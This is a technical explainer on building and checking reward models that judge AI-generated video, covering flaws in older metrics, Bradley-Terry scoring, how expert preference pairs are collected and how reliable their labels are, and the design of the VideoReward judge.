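# Reward models for video generation: how pairwise and pointwise judges are built from expert preferences and checked

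## What is a video reward model, and what is it used for?

A video reward model, also called a judge, is a model trained to predict which of two AI-generated videos people would prefer, or how highly they would rate a single video. Researchers usually train it on human annotators' judgments, then use it in place of annotators to rank video generators, which are models that produce video from a text prompt and sometimes a starting image. They also use it to pick the best of several clips and to provide the score that a generator is further trained to increase.

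A video generator might return two five-second clips for the prompt "a brown dog leaps to catch a red ball on a beach". Clip A is crisp, and any frame of it would pass for a photograph, but the dog barely leaves the sand and the ball slides through its muzzle. Clip B is soft and a little grainy, but the dog jumps and catches the ball. A person can say within seconds which clip they prefer, but older automatic scores predict that choice poorly.

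### Why fixed scores do not settle it

The oldest of these scores, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) and SSIM (structural similarity), measure how closely a video matches a reference copy, and this video of a dog has none. Even when a reference exists, blurry pixels that are mathematically close to it can earn a good score, as Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) point out in *WorldJen*.

Fréchet video distance (FVD) needs no matching original. It passes a large set of generated videos and a large set of real ones through a network that learned to recognise human actions, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features, and measures how far apart the two lie:

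FVD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real (r) and generated (g) features, and a lower FVD is better. FVD compares whole sets of videos, so it can't be used to judge which of two individual clips is better.

FVD can also score sets of videos oddly. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped real videos in two ways. One set had a fixed warp throughout each video, while the other had a slightly milder warp that changed from frame to frame, making the picture wobble badly. They write that most people would call the steady set closer to the originals, yet the wobbling set got the better FVD, 310.52 against 317.10 (lower is better). They could also lower FVD sharply by choosing a favourable subset from a pool of motionless clips. Using features from a different video network reduced the bias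 a good deal.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a related problem with images. In one case, extra sampling steps improved a learned preference score but worsened the image version of the metric. Two thirds of the worsening came from a single drift towards simpler, one-object compositions, so the metric was mostly measuring a difference in subject matter from the reference photographs.

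CLIP score can be computed for a single clip. CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared space, and the score is how close a frame lies to the prompt in that space. A video's score is the average over its frames, so shuffling them would not change it, which is a serious defect in a measure of video. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, tested CLIP score on three sets of human-labelled pairs. It picked the preferred video 57.3%, 52.7% and 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

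Benchmark suites such as VBench combine many specialised tools that each measure one quality, such as smooth motion or a consistent subject. Inbasekar and colleagues object that several of these tools shrink frames to 224×224 pixels, which hides subtle physics errors. The later VBench 2.0 uses yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model, which takes video frames and text as input and outputs text. These models tend to answer "yes", so scores cluster near the maximum.

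Human evaluation therefore remains the standard, according to a review of these metrics in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026). But it is slow. Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 votes to compare just six generators on 50 prompts, and annotators are far too slow to score every clip produced during a training run.

### How a generator makes a clip

Most current generators start from random noise and turn it into video in small steps. In flow matching, the now dominant recipe, training takes a real video x₀ and a sample of noise x₁ and blends them:

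xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes the blend of video and noise, the value of t and the prompt as input, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the video to the noise. To make a new clip, the sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. Diffusion models, which came earlier, typically predict the noise instead. Many systems train and sample on a compressed version of the video, which a decoder then expands into frames.

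One generator can produce both dogs from the same prompt because different starting noise gives a different clip. After that first draw, a plain flow sampler makes no more random choices. This is inconvenient for reinforcement learning, which depends on trying variations.

### Pairs, dimensions and ties

The two dog clips form a preference pair, together with their shared prompt and a label that marks the better clip. The label can also be a tie if the annotator prefers neither.

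Annotators often give a separate label for each aspect, or dimension, of the video. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoReward, a widely used judge with three dimensions. Visual quality covers what a still frame would show, such as clarity and detail. Motion quality covers stability, physical plausibility and how much movement there is. Text alignment measures how well the video matches the prompt. By these definitions, clip A should win on visual quality and clip B on motion quality. Clip B should also win on text alignment, since the prompt asked for a leap. If the prompt had been only "a brown dog on a beach", the clips would tie on text alignment, and the pair could have three different labels. The overall verdict therefore depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

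A tie is still useful information for the judge because it shows that the gap between the two videos is small. However, *GenRM-Flow* (2026), which had annotators compare motion quality alone, discarded tied pairs before training.

A pointwise judge scores one video at a time. It might give clip A 2.1 and, in a separate run, clip B 3.1, so B is preferred. A pairwise judge takes both clips as input and decides between them. *VA-Judger* (2026), for example, judges videos with sound. It receives the prompt and both clips, gives each clip a score from 1 to 10 on five dimensions, adds up the scores and ends with a sentence naming the winner. Unlike pointwise scores, these are produced with both clips as input, so a clip's scores from one pairing may not be comparable with its scores from another.

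*WorldReasonBench* (2026) recommends pairwise judging for choosing between close candidates and pointwise scoring for a training signal. One reason to train on pointwise scores is that they take fewer evaluations for larger groups. A pointwise judge scores a group of G clips in G evaluations, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes, while comparing every clip with every other takes G(G − 1)/2. For eight clips, that is 8 evaluations against 28. A pointwise judge can also discard every clip that scores below a threshold, which a judge that only compares clips cannot do.

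A pointwise judge scores one clip at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two. The terms describe the judge's input, not how people labelled its training data. VideoReward, for example, is pointwise even though it was trained on pairs of clips.

### From scores to preferences

The link between pairs and single scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

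P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the judge's scores for clips A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that each clip gets 50% of the verdicts. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring clip is predicted to get about 73%, so with scores of 2.1 for clip A and 3.1 for clip B, about 73% of verdicts should go to B and 27% to A. A gap of 2 raises the higher-scoring clip's share to 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

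During training, the judge scores both clips of a labelled pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the clip that people chose. If they chose B in the example, the loss is 0.31. If they chose A, the loss is 1.31, and a stronger update pushes the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best fit the labels. The plain formula doesn't allow for ties, so VideoReward uses an extended version.

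Bradley-Terry assumes that a preference depends on the quality of each item separately, not on any interaction between them. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for images. It may fail when, for example, an annotator forgives a dog that never leaves the ground in clip A until they see a proper jump in clip B. Single scores also can't express a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A pairwise judge can return such verdicts, which may be an advantage or a flaw.

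### What people do with a judge

Ranking generators requires less accuracy from a reward model than its other uses do. Inbasekar and colleagues ran six generators on the same 50 prompts and had a general vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade each video from 1 to 5 using detailed questionnaires. They compared the generators' scores on each prompt and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the wins. The top generator, Veo 3.1 Fast, was rated 378 points above the bottom one, on a scale where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. This gives it roughly a 90% chance of beating the bottom generator on a given prompt. The ranking had the same three tiers as the one from human votes. Predicting single votes was much harder. With weights fitted to human choices, the same judge's scores correctly predicted 62.6% of held-out votes, while annotators agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time on average.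 Errors on single clips partly cancel over 50 prompts, so a judge can rank generators well and still be unreliable on any one pair.

Choosing the best of N samples doesn't change the generator. The generator makes N clips from different noise, the judge scores them, and the user keeps the clip with the highest score. This takes N times as much computation as generating one clip. Wu and colleagues generated 32 videos for each of 200 prompts and took the top three according to each of several judges, including VideoRM, which they had trained. Five annotators then compared the selections. VideoRM's selections won an average of 72% of comparisons against CLIP's and between 62% and 67% against those of three judges trained on image preferences.

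The third use is post-training, which means training a finished generator further to raise the score that a judge gives its videos. This is the most demanding use for a judge, because the judge's mistakes now change the generator. Some teams therefore test a judge in more than one role. *RewardVerse* (2026) tests its judge against human ratings, against preference pairs and as a reward in training.

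### Post-training in brief

The textbook goal of post-training is to maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of a reference generator, normally the one before post-training. At the optimum, if one clip scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. At the smaller β, the judge's scores far outweigh what the generator learned earlier.

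Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps the ordinary training loss but multiplies each clip's contribution by the exponential of its reward, so a clip that scores one point higher counts about 2.7 times as much. Low-scoring clips have some weight too, so the generator still learns to imitate them slightly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs, without using a reward score during the update. It moves the generator's velocity predictions towards the preferred clip and away from the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the original generator. A judge can still label the pairs, and Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to relabel theirs.

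Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that generates several clips for one prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the rest. It subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update then makes the clip that scored 4 more likely and the clip that scored 2 less likely.

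Flow generators needed a modification first, because their samplers take no random steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added noise at each step without changing the overall distribution of outputs. In its experiments with image generators, training on a learned preference score without the KL penalty maintained image quality, but the variety of images collapsed. Training with a suitable penalty matched the reward and kept the variety, but took longer.

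GRPO has since spread quickly to video. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator trained with several rewards at once. Use of the KL penalty varies. The recipe in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses four reward models and omits the penalty, relying instead on clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing the generator. The persistent risk is reward over-optimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes visual reward models as especially vulnerable to this.

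### From image judges to video judges

The first reward models used for video were built for images. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS learned from people's choices between pictures, and video researchers used them to score frames one at a time. InstructVideo, an early attempt at post-training a video generator, used HPS v2 as its reward. According to Wu and colleagues, the mismatch between pictures and video caused visible artifacts, with twitching shapes and jittering colours.

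VideoRM, from 2024, added layers that pass information between frames. Its training data included 135,000 preference labels from GPT-4V, a vision-language model, because human labels cost too much. On three human-labelled test sets, VideoRM averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for the best image judge. VideoScore, from the same year, learned from human ratings of single videos instead.

Both had used short, low-resolution clips, but generators soon produced longer, higher-resolution video. When Liu and colleagues tested VideoScore on pairs from newer generators, it did no better than chance. They had professional annotators label 182,000 pairs from twelve generators and used them to train VideoReward, which was built on a small vision-language model and appeared in January 2025. Later datasets cover newer generators. The one behind *GenRM-Flow*, for example, has 84,597 pairs from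 ten generators, including Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.2.

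## How are expert preference pairs collected, and how reliable are the labels?

To build a preference dataset, researchers choose prompts, run several generators on them and pair the clips. Annotators label the pairs following written guidelines. The researchers then merge the labels, drop some pairs and set others aside for testing.

### Prompts, generators and clips

For VideoReward's training set, Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from the internet, sorted them into eight categories such as animals, food and vehicles, and expanded them with GPT-4o. They then removed repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe prompts and rewrote the rest with an in-house model. The final set had 16,000 prompts, from which twelve generators produced 108,000 clips. The researchers formed 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two different generators.

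In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to build a judge of cinematic quality. Their prompts, which number about 20,000, typically name both a subject and a look, such as a low-angle shot or cool colours. Four generators each made one clip per prompt.

WorldRewardBench, a set of preference pairs released with *WorldReasonBench*, concerns whether a video generator can predict what should happen next. It uses 130 of that benchmark's 436 requests. Each request combines a starting image with a prompt such as "after the person lets go, what happens?" A vision-language model wrote the prompts from descriptions of the images.

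The choice of generators ties a dataset to a particular period. VideoReward's training pairs come from generators released between June 2023 and September 2024, and the six newest produced 82% of the videos in the pairs, counting repeats. A judge's training examples from this dataset therefore mostly show the mistakes that generators made in 2024.

If pairs combine clips from different generators and annotators usually prefer one generator's clips, a judge can do well by recognising that generator's look. Pairs from a single generator rule out this shortcut. They are also closer to best-of-N selection and post-training, where all the clips come from one generator. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 single-generator pairs by varying the random seed.

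Of the 64,390 pairs in their full training set, 17,390 come from an existing dataset, VisionRewardDB, and cover five generators. Another 17,000 were labeled by rule, without human judgment. In 12,000 of those, a real video always beats a generated one. In the other 5,000, a clip made with the usual number of sampling steps beats a blurry one made with four or fewer.

Liu and colleagues built their test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, from clips that other researchers had already published. It has 26,457 labelled pairs, drawn from 4,923 clips that twelve generators made for 420 prompts. That is 95% of the 27,720 pairs possible with twelve clips per prompt, so the benchmark seems to include nearly every pairing, both those where one clip is clearly better and those that are close. Each clip appears in about eleven pairs on average, so the labels provide less independent evidence than 26,457 pairs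 with no clips in common would.

### Who the experts are

Han and colleagues describe their annotators as six experts from professional art academies. The acknowledgements list six aesthetic experts, presumably the same people, but only four are from art academies. The other two are from a university of technology and a university of finance and economics. Annotators needed specialist vocabulary and had to recognise, for example, Rembrandt lighting, where light from above and to one side leaves a bright triangle on the cheek.

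Liu and colleagues hired professional annotators and trained them with detailed guidelines and reference examples. "Professional" presumably means that they annotate for a living, not that they trained in film. Cheng and colleagues use the same word for the five people who labelled their 30,000 single-generator pairs. *GenRM-Flow*, whose pairs concern only motion, used 40 annotators.

WorldRewardBench had fifteen annotators. Some were researchers in video generation or multimodal evaluation, and others had practical experience with video generators. All of them took a one-hour training session that covered the interface, the rating scales, calibration examples and common failures. *WorldReasonBench* calls the resulting pairs "expert-annotated", which somewhat overstates an hour's training, though the task mostly requires everyday knowledge of how the world behaves, such as what happens when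 someone lets go of a rope.

### What the guidelines ask for

The guidelines can matter as much as the people. Han and colleagues used 15 criteria in three groups:

- Visual aesthetics has six: colour quality, time of day, lighting style, light source, light intensity and light direction.
- Visual fidelity has four: interactions between objects, obedience to physics, structural stability and sharpness.
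- Visual plausibility has five: shot size, composition, focal length, camera angle and richness of detail.

Under the VideoReward guidelines, the labels for the two dog clips record both clip A's sharp picture and clip B's believable catch. Under the *AesRM* guidelines, sharpness and impossible contact both belong to visual fidelity, so the annotator has to weigh one against the other and give a single label, which doesn't record the trade-off.

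Several of the 15 criteria also cover whether the clip follows the prompt. If the prompt asks for an extreme close-up, a beautiful wide shot fails on shot size. The "aesthetics" labels therefore partly measure how well a clip follows camera instructions.

Guidelines can also bias the labels. For motion, Liu and colleagues instruct annotators to look for clear movement and avoid still scenes. This is sensible when the prompt describes a leaping dog, but an annotator who applied it literally to a prompt for a sleeping dog would mark down the better clip.

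A judge trained on one group's visual-quality preferences may do little better than chance at predicting another's. Han and colleagues found that, with ties excluded, VideoReward's visual-quality score ranked the preferred video higher in 75.3% of pairs labelled for visual quality in VideoGen-RewardBench, but in only 52.9% of pairs in their own benchmark, AesVideo-Bench. Their simpler judge, AesRM-Base, showed the opposite pattern, with 68.9% on AesVideo-Bench and 51.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench. The benchmarks differ in clips and prompts as well as labelling guidelines, so the gaps can't be attributed to the labels alone.

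| Dataset | Annotators | Generators | Dimensions | Pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Professional annotators, three per pair | 12 | Visual quality, motion quality, text alignment, overall quality | 26,457 | Annotators can choose a tie on each dimension |
| AesVideo-Bench | Six art experts, two or three per pair | 4 | Aesthetics, fidelity, plausibility (15 criteria) | 2,639 | Tie allowed on each dimension; overall tie if the three labels add up to 0 |
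| *GenRM-Flow* data | 40 | 10 | Motion quality | 84,597 | Discarded before training |
| WorldRewardBench | 15 trained annotators, at least two per clip | 11, counting two lengths of Sora 2 clip separately | Reasoning, consistency, aesthetics | 5,969 | Score gap under 0.1 |
| *Reward Lightning* data | Five professionals for 30,000 pairs | One main generator, with others in 17,390 pairs | Visual quality, motion, text alignment | 64,390 | No rule in the description of the dataset |

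### Comparing two clips or rating each one

Most of these labels come from direct comparison. Han and colleagues score each of the three dimensions as 1 if clip A wins, −1 if clip B wins and 0 if they tie, then add the scores to get an overall preference. If clip A wins on aesthetics, clip B wins on fidelity and they tie on plausibility, the sum is 0 and the pair is an overall tie. The scores don't reflect margins, so a narrow win on one dimension cancels a large loss on another.

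WorldRewardBench derives its pairs from ratings of single clips. An annotator sees the starting image, the prompt and eight anonymous clips, and can replay each clip before scoring it. The annotator rates every clip from 1 to 5 on reasoning quality, temporal consistency and visual aesthetics. After averaging the annotators' ratings on each dimension, the researchers combine them:

S = 0.4 × reasoning + 0.3 × consistency + 0.3 × aesthetics

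For any two clips made for the same request, the one with the higher S wins.

Suppose one clip shows exactly the right outcome, with average picture quality and some visible glitches, and is rated 5, 3 and 3. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it scores 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. Another clip looks superb but gets a 3 for reasoning, which the scale describes as partly satisfying the prompt with clear reasoning errors. Its ratings of 3, 5 and 5 give it a score of 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.2, so it beats the correct clip. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the correct clip wins by 4.2 to 3.8.

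The result flips when the weight on reasoning exceeds one half. Annotators were told to treat reasoning as the primary criterion and not to reward looks alone. Reasoning has the largest single weight, but the other two dimensions together outweigh it, which is an odd choice for a benchmark meant to detect attractive videos that depict the world incorrectly.

*WorldReasonBench* tests 231 combinations of weights on a vision-language model's ratings of the clips. Each combination gave a ranking of the eleven generators, whose rank correlation with the human ranking stayed between 0.81 and 1.00. But the human ranking came from labels that already used the 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 weights, and a ranking of eleven generators can stay the same even when many individual pair labels change. The test doesn't show how many pair labels would flip under different weights.

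Rating clips can take fewer judgments than comparing them directly, because each rating can be used in many pairs. WorldRewardBench reports 4,719 sets of ratings for 1,432 clips, or 3.3 per clip, which yielded 7,295 candidate pairs. Having two people compare each of those pairs directly would have taken 14,590 judgments.

If the annotators underrate a clip, the mistake affects every pair that includes it, so the labels can be wrong in clusters. Annotators also differ in strictness, so if a clip happens to get an extra rating from a strict annotator, its average falls for reasons unrelated to the video. Showing eight clips together helps because the same person rates all of them, but the procedure then averages the ratings without correcting for strictness.

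Ratings are also coarse. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators compare clips and rate each one from 1 to 5, and report that people could still see subtle differences between clips with identical ratings. Judges trained on the comparisons were more accurate than judges trained on the ratings at every dataset size they tried. The test labels were also comparisons, which favored the judges trained on comparisons. Still, asking people directly seems to be the better way to learn which of two similar clips they prefer.

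### How a near-tie becomes a tie

Averaged ratings are rarely exactly equal, so WorldRewardBench counts a pair as a tie when its clips differ in S by less than 0.1. It labels a tie "both bad" if both clips score 2.0 or less, and "both good" otherwise. The final benchmark has 389 "both bad" ties and 170 "both good" ties, together about 9% of its pairs.

The threshold is narrow for ratings on a five-point scale. If two annotators give two clips identical ratings, and one of them then adds a single point for the first clip's aesthetics, the average for aesthetics rises by half a point and S rises by 0.15. That is enough to turn a tie into a win, even though aesthetics is one of the two dimensions with the smaller weight. With four annotators, the same extra point would raise S by only 0.075, and the pair would stay tied.

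### Quality controls

Annotation projects often start with a pilot round in which everyone labels the same small batch. The organisers use the disagreements to find and rewrite unclear guidelines before the main work starts. During the main work, they can mix in hidden test pairs with an obvious winner to catch annotators who have stopped paying attention. An annotator who guesses on 20 such pairs has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The accounts of VideoReward's data, AesVideo-Bench and WorldRewardBench mention neither check, and only those for VideoReward and WorldRewardBench describe any annotator training.

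All three rely on more than one opinion. In AesVideo-Bench, two experts label each pair independently. If they disagree, a third expert labels it and the majority decides. Because there are three possible labels, all three experts could give different answers, and Han and colleagues state no rule for that case. Labeling about 20,000 pairs twice, training data included, takes at least 40,000 judgments, or some 6,700 for each of the six experts.

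Liu and colleagues had three annotators label every pair. When the three disagreed, an additional reviewer decided the label and could overrule a two-to-one majority. Annotators also flagged unsafe videos, which the researchers removed.

We can estimate what these schemes achieve by ignoring ties and assuming that each annotator independently picks the better clip 80% of the time. That figure is realistic, because annotators agreed 66.9% of the time in the *WorldJen* votes that Inbasekar and colleagues collected. Two independent annotators would agree that often if each were right about 79% of the time.

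- A single annotator gives the right label 80% of the time.
- A majority of three gives it 89.6% of the time.
- Two annotators, with a third only when they disagree, also reach 89.6%, but need 2.32 labels per pair on average instead of three.
- Three annotators with a reviewer who settles disagreements reach 89.6% if the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and 94.4% if the reviewer is right 90% of the time.

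When three such annotators split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator. A reviewer who overrules the majority therefore improves the labels only if the reviewer is more accurate than the annotators. Under these assumptions, the reviewer would decide 48% of pairs, so one person's taste could strongly influence the dataset.

Real annotators are not independent, because they read the same guidelines and the same misleading clip can fool all of them. An extra opinion therefore improves reliability less than the calculation predicts.

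WorldRewardBench measures disagreement by subtracting the lowest rating from the highest for each clip and dimension. A clip is flagged for more annotators if this range exceeds 1 with two ratings, or 2 with three ratings. For example, ratings of 3 and 4 pass, but ratings of 2 and 4 do not. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 pass even though their range is also 2. The researchers collect at least four ratings for each flagged clip before averaging them.

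Unlike some projects, none of these three discards pairs on which annotators disagree as a general rule. *WorldReasonBench* explicitly rules out discarding ratings for disagreement alone.

### Measuring agreement

The share of cases in which two annotators agree is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when several people sort items into categories:

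κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if everyone labelled at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose three annotators label four pairs of videos. They choose A, A, A for pair 1; B, B, B for pair 2; A, A, B for pair 3; and B, B, tie for pair 4. Comparing the labels for each pair two at a time gives three comparisons. All three match for pairs 1 and 2, but only one of the three matches for each of pairs 3 and 4. The observed agreement is the average proportion of matches, (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓)/4 = 0.67.

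Of the twelve labels, five are A, six are B and one is a tie, so the agreement expected by chance is (5/12)² + (6/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.43. The observed agreement is 67%, which gives κ = (0.67 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) = 0.41. Much of the observed agreement could therefore be due to chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. In the data that Han and colleagues used for the last stage of training their judge, 78% of the labels for visual plausibility are ties. Two experts labelling at random in those proportions, with the remaining labels split evenly between A and B, would agree 64% of the time. If the experts actually agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.45.

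Neither Han and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report annotator agreement in their accounts of the annotation, and Cheng and colleagues give no figure where they describe their dataset. Han's and Liu's teams could have filled this gap, since Han's had at least two labels for every pair and Liu's had three.

WorldRewardBench reports annotator agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha allows the number of annotators to vary and can count larger differences more heavily, whereas Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of categories and would treat ratings of 3 and 4 as just as far apart as 1 and 5. Alpha is 0.723 for reasoning, 0.648 for temporal consistency, 0.649 for aesthetics and 0.744 for the combined score. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so temporal consistency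 and aesthetics fall just short of the lower threshold.

*WorldReasonBench* also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.936 for the combined score. This estimates the reliability of the averaged ratings, which is higher than a single rater's reliability because individual errors partly cancel. All of these figures were calculated after the extra round of annotation for disputed clips.

The high agreement figures come from ratings of clips that vary very widely in quality. The best generator, Seedance 2.0, averaged 3.82 on the combined score, and the worst, LTX 2.3, averaged 1.21. Annotators easily agree that a good clip is better than a terrible one, which raises alpha and the intraclass correlation. Agreement about two good clips could be much lower.

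We can roughly estimate the effect on pair labels by assuming that combined scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across clips, which is plausible given that the generators' averages alone have a standard deviation of 0.8. A reliability of 0.936 then implies a typical error of about 0.25 in each clip's score and about 0.36 in the gap between two clips. If the errors are normally distributed, two truly equal clips would score within 0.1 of each other only 22% of the time, and the other 78% of such pairs would get a winner by chance.

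The wrong clip would win about 20% of the time when the true gap is 0.2 points, but about 0.1% of the time when the gap is 1 point. So the same dataset can have nearly perfect labels for pairs with a large gap and poor labels for close pairs.

### How filtering changes the difficulty

Tied and disputed pairs tend to be close ones. Removing them gives cleaner labels but also makes the benchmark easier. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones scores 78% on a set of 60 clear pairs and 40 close ones. If the researchers drop 30 of the close pairs, the same judge scores 86%.

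AesVideo-Bench removes close pairs at an earlier stage. Experts compared the four clips for each prompt, and Han and colleagues kept only the best and the worst, the pair with the widest gap of the six possible. If clip quality follows a normal distribution and the experts rank the clips correctly, the average gap in these pairs is about 1.8 times that between two random clips. This helps explain why fewer than 1% of the benchmark's pairs are overall ties, even though individual dimensions can have many. Picking the best of several similar clips is harder than judging these pairs.

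WorldRewardBench filters in the opposite direction. It kept every pair with a score gap of up to 1.5, including ties, along with 90% of pairs with gaps between 1.5 and 2, 35% of those between 2 and 3, and 15% of those above 3. This cut 7,295 candidate pairs to 5,969 and lowered the share with gaps above 1.5 from 36% to 22%. It also makes the benchmark much harder, since one judge was right on 89.1% of pairs with gaps above 1.5 but only 47.5% of those with gaps of 0.5 or less. However, the close pairs that now make up more of the benchmark also have the least reliable labels.

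The researchers also randomised which clip is A and which is B, so that each position wins exactly 2,705 times and a judge that always answers "A" does no better than chance. In AesVideo-Bench, A wins 47.8% of the time and B wins 51.3%, so always answering "B" would do only slightly better than chance.

Researchers have to separate training pairs from test pairs. If two pairs share a prompt or a clip and one is in each set, the judge can score better because it has already seen the material. Liu and colleagues reserved 13,000 validation pairs with prompts that never appear in training, and their benchmark uses clips from a separate source. AesVideo-Bench comes from the same pool as its judge's training data, with the same generators and the same six experts. It tests whether the judge has learned those experts' preferences, which is narrower than testing whether it would satisfy other viewers.

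### The limit that label errors set

Even a perfect judge can't reach 100% on a benchmark with wrong labels. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, the judge picks the truly better clip with probability a, and its mistakes are independent of the label errors. With only two possible answers, the judge matches the label in two cases. Either both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. The measured accuracy is

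m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.15, a perfect judge scores 85%, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 78%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 71%. Label errors therefore also shrink the differences between judges. Rearranging the formula gives m = e + a(1 − 2e), so a 10-point difference in true accuracy becomes a 7-point difference in measured accuracy. A judge that guesses at random still scores 50%.

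Solving the formula for true accuracy gives the estimate a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e). A measured accuracy of 74% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80% if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 84% if 15% are. Without an estimate of e, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 26 points comes from the judge's errors and how much from wrong labels. This is a problem for VideoGen-RewardBench and AesVideo-Bench, which lack the agreement figures needed to estimate e.

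The independence assumption usually fails, because judges and annotators find the same pairs difficult. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with perfect labels and a perfect judge. On the other half, 30% of labels are wrong and the judge is right 60% of the time. Overall, 15% of labels are wrong and the judge's true accuracy is 80%, so the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 71%. The actual measured accuracy is 77%, and applying the formula in reverse to that figure would overestimate the judge's true accuracy as 89%. A perfect judge's measured accuracy would still be 85%, because it would disagree with only the wrong labels.

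An imperfect judge can exceed that limit by making the same mistakes as the annotators. If the annotators consistently favour crisp clips over physically correct ones, a judge trained on their labels will learn the same preference. It could then score above 85% on their test pairs, higher than a judge that always picked the better clip.

Calling a label wrong also assumes that the pair has a right answer. Suppose 60% of viewers prefer clip B and 40% prefer clip A. A majority vote of three randomly chosen viewers would still pick A about 35% of the time. A judge that correctly predicts the majority of viewers would then be marked wrong, even though nobody on the panel made a mistake.

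## How is a judge built that scores one video at a time?

Developers usually turn a vision-language model into a pointwise judge by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state into a score, then training it until the scores agree with human labels. VideoReward works this way, and each of the later judges below changes part of its design.

### VideoReward: frames and marker tokens

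Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. That is small for a judge, since two of the other judges they tested have 12 billion and 40 billion parameters. They retrained the whole vision encoder but adjusted the language part with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

VideoReward samples two frames per second at roughly 448×448 pixels, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames. If it took eight frames from every clip instead, a three-second clip would have a frame every 0.375 seconds and a six-second clip one every 0.75 seconds, so the same leap would look twice as fast in the longer clip. Liu and colleagues found that a constant interval made motion scores markedly better. Even with frames half a second apart, though, the ball in clip A could pass through the dog's muzzle entirely between two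 frames.

The judge produces three scores, one from each of three marker tokens added to the input. The input starts with the video, followed by instructions for visual quality and a marker, instructions for motion quality and a second marker, and finally the prompt and the text-alignment marker. Each position in the model can use only what comes before it, so the visual and motion markers have access to the video but not the prompt. A single linear layer turns the model's final state at each marker into a score. The instructions specify ratings from 0 to 10, but the model never writes any, and the scores have no fixed range. Liu and colleagues normalise the three scores on a validation set and average them to get an overall score.

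Earlier judges often read every score from the last token, after the prompt, so the same clip could get different visual-quality scores with different prompts. The markers prevent this, but they also stop the motion score from depending on the prompt. The model's instructions penalise stillness, much as the annotators' guidelines do, so a still clip can get a lower motion score even when the prompt called for stillness.

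The markers changed accuracy only a little. On VideoGen-RewardBench with ties excluded, motion accuracy rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, visual quality fell from 76.3% to 75.7%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 73.5%. The main argument for using them is that they keep the dimensions separate.

### Learning from ratings, comparisons and ties

Liu and colleagues trained three otherwise identical judges, one on their annotators' ratings and two on their comparisons. The regression judge minimises the squared difference between its score and the human rating. The Bradley-Terry judge learns only from pairs with a winner, and the third also learns from ties. All three read their scores from the last token. The table gives their accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, first with ties excluded and then included.

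| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 73.6% / 54.2% | 65.6% / 61.2% | 71.0% / 52.6% | 70.2% / 58.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.1% / 52.3% | 73.5% / 59.4% | 71.6% / 53.1% | 72.6% / 61.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with ties | 76.3% / 60.5% | 72.4% / 64.6% | 72.1% / 53.6% | 73.4% / 61.5% |

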